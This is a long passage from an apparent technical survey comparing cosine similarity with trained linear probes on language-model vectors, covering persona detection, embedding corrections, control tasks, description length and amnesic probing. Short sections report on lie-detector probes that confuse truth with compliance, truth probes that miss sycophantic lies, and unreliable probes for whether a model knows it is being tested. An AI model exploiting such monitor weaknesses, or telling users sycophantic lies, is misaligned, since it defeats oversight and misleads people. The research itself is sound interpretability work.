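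The results are AUC values (area under the curve). For one persona, the AUC is the probability that a random vector from that persona gets a higher score for it than a random vector from another persona, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores of both groups follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.77 means that their averages are about one standard deviation apart, and 0.97 means 2.7. These are the averages over all 30 personas:

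| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, 10 directions chosen with labels | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, 10 directions chosen by variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The probe's AUC is about 0.2 higher than full-space cosine's in all three models. Replacing cosine with straight-line distance changed the AUC by less than 0.02, so the problem is using the full space, not the cosine formula.

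However, part of the probe's lead may come from the scoring. Ten neighbours can have at most ten different personas, so at least 20 of the 30 personas score zero. If all ten neighbours have the wrong persona, the vector's score for the right one is zero, tied with most other vectors' scores for that persona, even if the eleventh neighbour had the right one. The probe's scores have no such ties. The three cosine rows are easier to compare with each other because they all use ten neighbours.

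### Directions chosen with labels or by variance

The trained probe has 4,096 weights for each persona. Sun and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to these weights and kept the ten strongest directions. They repeated the cosine test using only the parts of the vectors that lie in the subspace spanned by those directions. This closed between 59% and 69% of the gap between the original cosine test and the probe. They found the directions from the training conversations alone, so the labels of the test conversations could not influence them.

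These directions account for little of the vectors' length. For Llama, the share of squared length in a subspace of this kind fell by 0.7 percentage points over a conversation. Sun and colleagues describe this as a relative decline of about 18%, so the share must have started at about 4%. The other 96% has much more influence on a cosine computed over the full space.

The improvement might have come from using only ten dimensions rather than from the labels, since nearest neighbours can be unreliable in thousands of dimensions. The last row of the table controls for this by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and needs no labels. Ten PCA directions did worse than the full space in all three models, and no other number from 1 to 50 helped either.

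Suppose each vector has a topic coordinate anywhere between −10 and 10 and a persona coordinate of either −1 or 1. If only one direction can be kept, PCA keeps the topic because its values vary more, while a method that uses the persona labels keeps the persona. Sun and colleagues point out that statisticians have long known this distinction, and they present their result as evidence that it matters for chat models.

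"Persona" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The instructions describing each persona are part of the input, and the same 30 sets of instructions appear in both training and test conversations, so the probe could be recognising their wording rather than anything like a personality. This does not undermine the comparison between the methods, because the same wording was also available to the cosine method.

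### Where the gain disappears

Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on 1,000 single sentences from SST-5, a collection that grades sentiment in five steps. For comparison, they had the classifier predict only the emotion of a persona, which also has five classes. The table shows how much the label-guided subspace changed the AUC of the cosine test:

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
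| Persona's emotion, about 9,000 vectors | +0.096 | +0.130 | +0.154 |
| Persona's emotion, about 1,000 vectors | +0.081 | +0.046 | +0.077 |
| Sentiment of single sentences, 1,000 vectors | −0.024 | +0.013 | −0.063 |

For sentiment, the benefit of the subspace disappeared, but the probe still led full-space cosine by 0.029 to 0.091. Their conclusion that sentiment shows no mismatch between cosine and probe is therefore slightly too strong.

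The number of classes cannot explain the difference, and the middle row shows that the amount of data explains only some of it. The two tasks also use different inputs, long conversations with instructions in one and isolated sentences in the other. In the first task, a classifier can get a persona's emotion right by recognising the persona, whereas every test sentence in SST-5 is new. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

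Even for personas, the benefit depends on having plenty of labelled vectors. With only the 600 vectors from the first reply of each conversation, the label-guided subspace raised Llama's AUC by 0.089 but lowered Qwen's by 0.005 and Mistral's by 0.003. Using only the last reply gave nearly the same result for Qwen and Mistral. Each persona had 20 vectors in these tests, and the 10 used for training were probably too few to find the right directions in these two models.

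### Centring, whitening and other corrections

Using labels to find a subspace is impractical without knowing in advance which property will matter. Several corrections need only a large sample of vectors. Let **e** be a vector, **μ** the mean of the sample, and **μ̂** the mean scaled to length 1.

- Centring subtracts the mean, giving **e** − **μ**.
- Removing the mean direction gives **e** − (**e**·**μ̂**)**μ̂**, which has no component along the mean.
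- Removing top components means centring the vectors and then deleting the few directions along which they vary most.
- Whitening centres the vectors and divides their values along each principal direction by the standard deviation there.

Centring changed the AUC of the cosine test for personas by less than 0.005. Removing the top 1 to 25 components left the AUC about the same or slightly lower. This makes sense if the shared part of the vectors raises all cosines about equally, which would not change their order.

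Whitening changes the cosines most. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), it reduced the average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to nearly zero. But cosines that are more spread out do not necessarily reflect the property of interest. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise. Ten of 4,096 directions would then account for only 0.24% of the squared length on average, compared with the 4% they seem to account for in Llama. Sun and colleagues did not test whitening, but it seems unlikely to close the gap they found.

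Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared all these corrections on MMTEB, the large multilingual collection of tests for text embeddings. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points:

| Model | Length of mean | Centring | Mean direction removed | Top component removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
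| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

For vectors of length 1, the squared length of the mean vector equals the average cosine between two random texts. E5's mean vector has length 0.85, so its average cosine is 0.72. Models with a large mean gained the most from the milder corrections, but every gain in the table is less than one point.

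In a larger comparison of 38 models, removing the mean direction clearly improved classification for 29 and clearly harmed none. Ren and colleagues report that they deliberately added models with a large mean after noticing that such models benefit, so the count is weak evidence about embedding models in general.

Whitening hurt all five models in the table, although it greatly raised BERT's sentence similarity score in *Just Rank*. Differences in training may explain this. BERT learned to predict missing words, which doesn't require its cosines to be meaningful. Embedding models learn to give related texts a high cosine, so their directions already have useful weights, which whitening discards.

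Another correction weights directions by how much the data vary along them, which is the reverse of whitening. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, used it to compare probes instead of texts. If **u** and **v** are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the corrected cosine is

$$\frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{u}}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{v}}}$$

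The corrected cosine is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same data. Ying and colleagues trained probes on vectors from Llama-3.3-70B and used AUC to measure how well a probe trained on one dataset classified another. For eight general language datasets, the plain cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 6% of the variance in AUC, and the corrected cosine explained 94%. For ten datasets about truthfulness, the figures were 44% and 98%.

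Plain cosine does badly here because two probes can have very different weights in directions along which the data hardly vary, and these differences barely affect their scores. The correction helps explain why a probe transfers, but it is less useful for predicting whether one will, because it requires labelled data from the second dataset. Anyone with those data can test the first probe on them directly.

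### Metres, kilograms and seconds

Physical quantities make a good test of similarity because people don't have to rate how similar they are. *2 metres* is closer to *3 metres* than to *7 metres*, and *1 metre* equals *100 centimetres*. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. They took one phrase as an anchor and checked whether phrases for closer quantities had higher cosines with it. They report Kendall's τ multiplied by 100, where τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

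To find out whether the cosines merely gave the dimensions the wrong weights, Opitz and Michail trained a linear regression on the absolute differences between two vectors. It predicts the physical distance as a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i w_i\,|u_i-v_i|$$

plus a constant. On held-out data, this raised the average τ only from 33.4 to 36.4, or from 66.9% to 68.4% of pairs in the right order. The largest gain was 12.3 points, for E5-large-v2, but five of the 24 models got worse, one of them by 8.9 points. No model reached 52. Opitz and Michail conclude that badly weighted dimensions are not the main problem. They also cite another 2026 study in which the original similarity function of such models was already close to the best available.

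The conclusion holds for weights on the existing dimensions, but the regression could miss information that a probe on single phrases would find. Suppose a vector encodes a length in metres as the sum of two entries. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both represent 3 metres, and (6, 0) represents 6 metres. With positive weights, the regression places (3, 0) farther from (0, 3) than from (6, 0). A probe that computes the sum for each vector separately gets all three lengths right. The experiment therefore does not show that the vectors lack the quantities.

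Opitz and Michail suggest, plausibly, that the cosines are poor because the models respond to how numbers are written. For example, two popular models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, gave *2.5 metres* a higher cosine with *7.5 metres* than with *3 metres*. In a separate test with random numbers, they measured the difference in spelling by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For 19 of the 24 models, cosines were more closely related to spelling than to numerical value. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, τ was 47.6 for spelling and 11.7 for value.

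Spelling has a similar influence on chat models when they answer in words, so cosine similarity cannot be its only source. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, and edit distance alone about 21%. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, edit distance still explained 16%. Marjieh and colleagues also cite a study in which linear probes recovered the values of numbers from language models' vectors during addition problems, so a probe on single phrases may be worth trying with embedding models too.

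### Who did what to whom

Cosine similarity also does poorly at capturing the roles that people play in a sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared *the lawyer saved the author* with *the author saved the lawyer*, which reverses the roles, and *the author was saved by the lawyer*, which keeps them. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the cosine was higher for the sentence with reversed roles, but human raters judged the passive sentence more similar. The researchers had rescaled each dimension beforehand, so a few dominant dimensions cannot explain the result.

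A classifier found little more in the sentence vectors. Denning and colleagues wrote harder sentences with 12 different structures, such as *it was the milk that the man gave the woman*. They trained a linear classifier to decide whether the roles in two sentences were the same, using the difference between the sentences' vectors. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the same kind of classifier reached 79% when it used the attention weights of one component of BERT. These weights control how much information each word's vector takes from the other words. BERT evidently encoded the roles, even though they were hard to read from its sentence vectors.

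This test also used pairs. Subtracting the vectors in the opposite order reverses the sign of every entry without changing the correct answer, and a linear classifier handles that badly. Joining the vectors end to end did not help, but it creates much the same difficulty. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a linear classifier can succeed at the task, as it did with attention weights, where it scored 79%.

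The result for negation is closer to the persona result. In a model that matches images with captions, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted each concept's vector from the vector for the same concept preceded by "not". The differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 across concepts, so negation has a fairly consistent direction. Ranking images along that direction distinguished images without a concept from images with it, with an AUC of 0.70. The paper concludes that the vectors encode negation but the usual similarity score fails to use it. But an AUC of 0.70 is far from reliable, so even a better scoring method might often get negation wrong.

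### Searching memories by date or place

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Axis-LoRA* that a correction can help with one property and harm another when searching personal memories. Their test memories were short texts that mention a date, a place, a person or thing, and an event. Changing the date moved a memory's vector by only 1.0% to 2.8% of the average cosine distance between two memories, about as much as changing a random word, or less. Changing the place moved it by 9% to 13%.

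They then searched the memories with queries such as "This event happened on 2024-06-15" and counted how often the right memory was among the first ten results. One correction was a linear map, fitted by regression, that turns the vector of a memory into something close to the vector of the matching query. The other was a small neural network. The table gives the range over three embedding models, with changes in percentage points:

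| Query about | Cosine alone | Change with linear map | Change with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| date | 3.9% to 7.2% | +0.6 to +3.9 | +8.9 to +14.4 |
| place | 23.1% to 30.5% | −7.9 to −3.8 | −3.0 to +0.3 |
| person or thing | 15.2% to 16.3% | −6.2 to −3.9 | +2.5 to +6.1 |
| event | 25.4% to 31.2% | +0.3 to +3.3 | −8.1 to +0.6 |

The linear map slightly improved searches by date and event but made searches by place or person clearly worse. This does not prove that the information is encoded nonlinearly, because the linear map and the neural network also had different training goals. The linear map was trained only to reproduce the matching query's vector, while the neural network was also trained to push away wrong answers, including copies of the memory with a different date or place.

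Kim and colleagues call the neural network's 15% to 18% on dates far short of useful retrieval. But many memories share a date, and they calculate that even exact word matching would find the right one in the first ten results only about 43% of the time. As a share of that 43%, the network raised performance from 9–17% to roughly 40%. It also had little data, since cross-validation on 662 memories leaves about 530 for training. More training examples might have prevented some of the losses on places and events.

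The paper concludes that the problem has to be fixed inside the embedding model, and proposes adding small sets of trainable weights to its later layers. On four sets of more realistic memory questions, the average share of relevant memories in the first ten results was 58.9% for the unmodified Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, 59.2% with neural networks applied to the finished vectors, and 60.2% with the added weights. Neither method changed the results of ordinary searches much.

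## What a trained classifier can and cannot show

Unlike cosine similarity, a probe is trained on labelled examples, so its success may owe as much to the training as to the vectors. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups worked out how much this undermines the method and asked whether a model uses the information a probe finds in it. More recent studies mostly address two practical problems: a label may correlate with another property, and a probe may fail on new data.

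### Fitting any labels at all

A linear probe in *d* dimensions has *d* + 1 parameters (*d* weights and a threshold). It can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 training vectors, provided the vectors are in general position (in a plane, for example, three points must not lie on one line). This is because requiring an output of exactly +1 or −1 for each vector, according to its label, gives *d* + 1 linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels are. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that even with twice as many vectors, a linear classifier can fit half of all possible labellings. A probe on a chat model's 4,096-dimensional vectors can therefore fit 4,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect training score does not show that the vectors encode the labelled property.

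Probes that are small neural networks also memorise their training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counted 591 probes that had the right answer among their top ten predictions for at least 95% of training examples. On test examples, 426 of these probes had the right answer in their top ten less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 did at least 50% of the time.

One can also use the counting argument in reverse, to argue that a probe is too small to have memorised its data. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) does this for a probe that ends in a linear classifier with ten inputs. Such a classifier can fit every labelling of at most 11 points, and the smaller of the two classes contained 48 questions. But the earlier part of the probe may add capacity, as the paper concedes, and a classifier that cannot fit every labelling of 48 points may still fit one of them by luck.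 The better evidence comes from testing the probe on each question after training it on all the others. The probe got 29 of the 48 right, or 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

### Random labels as a control

Held-out sentences consist mostly of words that also occur in the training sentences, so a probe could do well by remembering each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how good probes are at this. They used vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in its sentence, and trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags. They then invented a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in all sentences. *Dog*, for instance, might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising the word and remembering its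 tag. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on random tags}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost equally well on real tags. But the large neural probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors of nouns have something in common. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

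Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the ideal probe for the control task would be a lookup table, and that remembering which words are nouns is a legitimate part of knowing a language. Low selectivity also shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained a prompt that makes the language model itself produce the tags. This method reached 74% on random tags, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that vectors cannot encode random labels. The vectors do encode the identity of each word, which is all that determines its random tag.

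A simpler safeguard is to test the classifier on words that were not in its training set. Memorising the training words does not help it predict the random tag of an unseen word. The 2016 word-vector classifiers were tested on unseen words, so the objection does not affect them, but it does affect Köhn's grammar tests, in which many words occurred in both the training and test sets.

Researchers now also design controls for specific shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into an attempt to answer directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among vectors from the same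 position. All 50 probes still beat the control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Selectivity can mislead when the aim is to compare vectors. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe is more selective on the second layer only because random tags are harder to learn from it. That difference may mean the first layer's higher accuracy comes from recognising words, as Hewitt and Liang suggest, but it is not direct evidence about parts of speech.

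Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, a sender has both the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender tries to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, transmitting that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9 and 5.5 bits when *p* is 1/45.

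The receiver does not have the trained probe, however. In the version called online coding, the sender first transmits a small block of *n*₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on this block and use it for the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

$$L=n_1\log_2K-\sum_{i\ge 2}\;\sum_{j\in\text{block }i}\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j\mid\mathbf{x}_j)$$

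where **x**ⱼ is a vector, *y*ⱼ is its label, and *p*ᵢ₋₁ is the probe trained on all blocks before block *i*. A rule that a few examples reveal gives a short code. Memorising gives a long one, because the probe has to meet each word before it can predict its tag.

Voita and Titov used the same tags and ELMo vectors as Hewitt and Liang, with a neural probe. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| Vectors | Accuracy, real tags | random tags | Code length, real tags | random tags |
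|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, since a random tag never depends on the sentence. But the code for the random tags was almost twice as long. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The first layer also ranks above the second by code length, but below it by selectivity. Code length is probably the better guide to the order of the layers, because that comparison uses only the real tags.

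Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. A probe on the first layer still tagged 95.7% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The code lengths differed much more clearly, at 294 thousand bits for the randomized model and 192 thousand for the trained one. High accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model learned anything about grammar from training.

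Description length depends on the kind of probe and the training procedure as well as on the vectors. Stretching the vectors along some directions preserves all the linearly readable information, but it can make a label quicker or slower to learn.

### The sentence already contains the answer

Pimentel and colleagues went further and questioned whether it makes sense to look for information in vectors at all. They define the information that a vector *R* contains about a label *T* as the reduction in uncertainty it brings:

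$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the vector, and *H*(*T*|*R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence *S*, and no computation can add information about *T* that *S* lacks, so *I*(*T*;*R*) is at most *I*(*T*;*S*). If different sentences always get different vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the two quantities are equal. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) supports the assumption that different sentences get different vectors in current language models.

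By this definition, a trained model, a random one and an encrypted copy of the sentence all contain the same amount of information about parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the vectors. They also advise against simple probes, because any real probe gives only a lower limit on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the limit closest to the true amount.

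An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows why the total amount of information in a representation is not the most useful quantity. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore context. In theory, one can work out the word from its BERT vector and then look up its fastText vector, so the BERT vector must contain at least as much information. Yet in six of eleven languages, the best probes they could train extracted less information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one candidate for that definition.

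The argument refutes the claim that a successful probe proves a model has added information. It does not refute the weaker claim that a property is easy to read from one set of vectors and hard to read from another, which is what someone building on the vectors needs to know. A test on unseen words depends on this difference, because a lookup table can recover every known word's labels from its vector but cannot label a new word.

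Some vectors do lose information. The sum of the word vectors is the same for *the lawyer saved the author* and *the author saved the lawyer*, so no probe can use it to tell who saved whom.

### Readable but not necessarily used

When a probe succeeds in detecting a property, researchers often conclude that the model relies on it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which the property was useless for the task. In one version of the data, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then probed the models' sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both the past and present tense.

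For the simplest model, which adds up word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 82.2% when the model was trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.4% when it was trained on an equally large mixed set. The test was repeated with three other models and with the number of the subject and of the object. Making the property useless for the model's task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

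Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the models started with. When the simplest model started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 84% to 60%, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, the model classified whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe identified which strings contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the task.

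Finding out what a model uses requires changing its vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it used. For a vector **h** and a single direction **w**, this means replacing **h** by

$$\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

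They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its accuracy at predicting words was originally 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | with random directions deleted |
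|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find the start and end of phrases quite well, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. In this test, however, BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase boundaries may matter slightly. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much deleting the property harmed predictions, but six properties are too few to establish that there is none.

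The large drops are also less convincing than they look, because deleting 738 of 768 directions removes nearly all of the representation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, the original method did less damage than deleting random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used the property. They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per class, the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. For the 45 tags, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 90% to 17%. Word prediction fell to 65%, compared with 94% after deleting 45 random directions. BERT therefore does use parts of speech, but less than the original experiment suggested.

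Recent work also shows that probes can read information that a model makes little use of. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read nesting depth in transformers trained on balanced brackets, even for unfamiliar sequences, yet deleting the directions the probes used had almost no effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) located directions that link a concept to its parent category. These directions were readable and influenced the output in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they were often readable with little influence on the output.

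*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that a probe can have a large weight on a feature that is rarely active. The paper examined a probe for true and false statements using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features chosen both by how active they were and by how closely they matched the probe's weights changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for features chosen by their match with the weights alone.

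Showing that a model relies on a property therefore requires an intervention, and a probe is only the first step. This limitation matters much more for studying how a chat model works than for studying word vectors. The prediction task in word2vec serves only to produce the vectors, so whether word2vec "uses" gender hardly matters. Ravichander and colleagues likewise accept probes as a way to find out what information vectors offer to a later application.

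### Labels that go along with something else

A probe learns whatever separates the training classes, which may not be the property the researcher intended. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested earlier probes meant to detect whether a model is telling the truth. Most had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 on a test in which the model plays someone who states falsehoods. But a true answer often also complies with the instructions. When the test separated truth from compliance, every earlier probe fell below 0.5, except one whose results had been reversed all along. An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

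Shuffling the training labels cannot detect this problem, because it breaks their link not only with correctness but also with question difficulty, length and everything else that might have helped the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. Shuffling lowered the AUC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to 0.49, and the paper concludes that the probe detects correctness and not some spurious pattern. That does not follow, because the AUC would also have fallen if the probe had relied on difficulty or length.

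Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text is more informative. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. On a set of prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On a second set, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, but the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they are partly detecting the appearance of harm.

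*Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with misleading wording to test whether probes can identify which capabilities a query requires. The probes were right about the capability in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or text embeddings. This is good evidence that the probes use more than wording, or at least more than these classifiers can detect.

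### Probes on new data

Even a probe that passes such checks may work only on data like its training data. How well probes transfer varies greatly between properties. The probes in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) recognised ungrammatical sentences even when the type of error was new to them, though they did somewhat better on familiar types. The probes in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) rated how well language learners write. On texts from new collections, their agreement with human ratings fell from 0.59 to 0.38 (1 is perfect), and they were hardly better than the baseline. According to the paper, they may have relied on the language and topic of the texts.

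A probe's performance can depend more on its training data than on the property it is meant to detect. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how much more text a model was going to write. When tested on other datasets, probes trained on natural text beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 combinations, while those trained on artificial text did so in only 2 of 28.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) followed up on conflicting results about truthfulness by training probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe trained on one of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did no better on statements that the model had to make while pretending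 to be dishonest. A probe trained on those statements had an AUC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

Poor transfer between datasets does not prove that a model lacks a common direction for truth, because the probe may have missed it. Suppose true statements in one dataset have the values (1, 3) along two directions and false ones have (−1, −3), while in a second dataset true statements have (1, −3) and false ones have (−1, 3). A probe trained on the first dataset might use the weights (1, 3) and label a statement true when the weighted sum is positive. In the second dataset, true statements then get 1 − 9 = −8 and false ones get +8, so the probe gets every one wrong. A probe trained on both datasets can use the weights (1, 0) and get every statement right.

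The common direction was of little use for changing the model's behaviour. In the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, moving the vectors along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while moving them along the common direction lowered the odds by about 7%.

### Comparing one probe with another

The corrected cosine for comparing probes, known as the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variance in how well these truth probes transferred. Ying and colleagues have since shown why the fit is so close. Let *s* be the distance between the average scores that a probe gives to the two classes in the new data, measured in standard deviations. If the classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

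$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{corrected cosine}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The second formula also assumes that a probe trained on the new data would separate its classes almost perfectly.

| *s* | AUC | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
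| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off as *s* grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. The close fit therefore comes largely from arithmetic and is not a discovery about how models represent truth. The fit weakens when the assumptions fail. The variance explained fell to 79% for probes that take the difference between the two class averages.

Plain cosines can make two probes look more different than they are in practice. Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models to models derived from them. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), but the old probes' AUC on the first set of prompts changed by no more than 0.03.

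Probe scores are much less reliable for comparing models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common method for measuring whether a model can tell that it is being tested. The method takes the average vector for prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and checks how well the resulting direction separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and tried all 36 pairings, keeping the task text identical.

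Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 when only the wording for ordinary use changed. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the wording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Directions from different framings had an average cosine of only 0.37, but this is weaker evidence because plain cosines between probes are unreliable.

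More test items would hardly make the ranking of models more reliable. The usual design with one framing has a reliability of 0.018, where 1 means that a score ranks the models with complete reliability. Noël calculates that an unlimited number of items would raise this only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.54.

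## Comparing whole networks with a single similarity score

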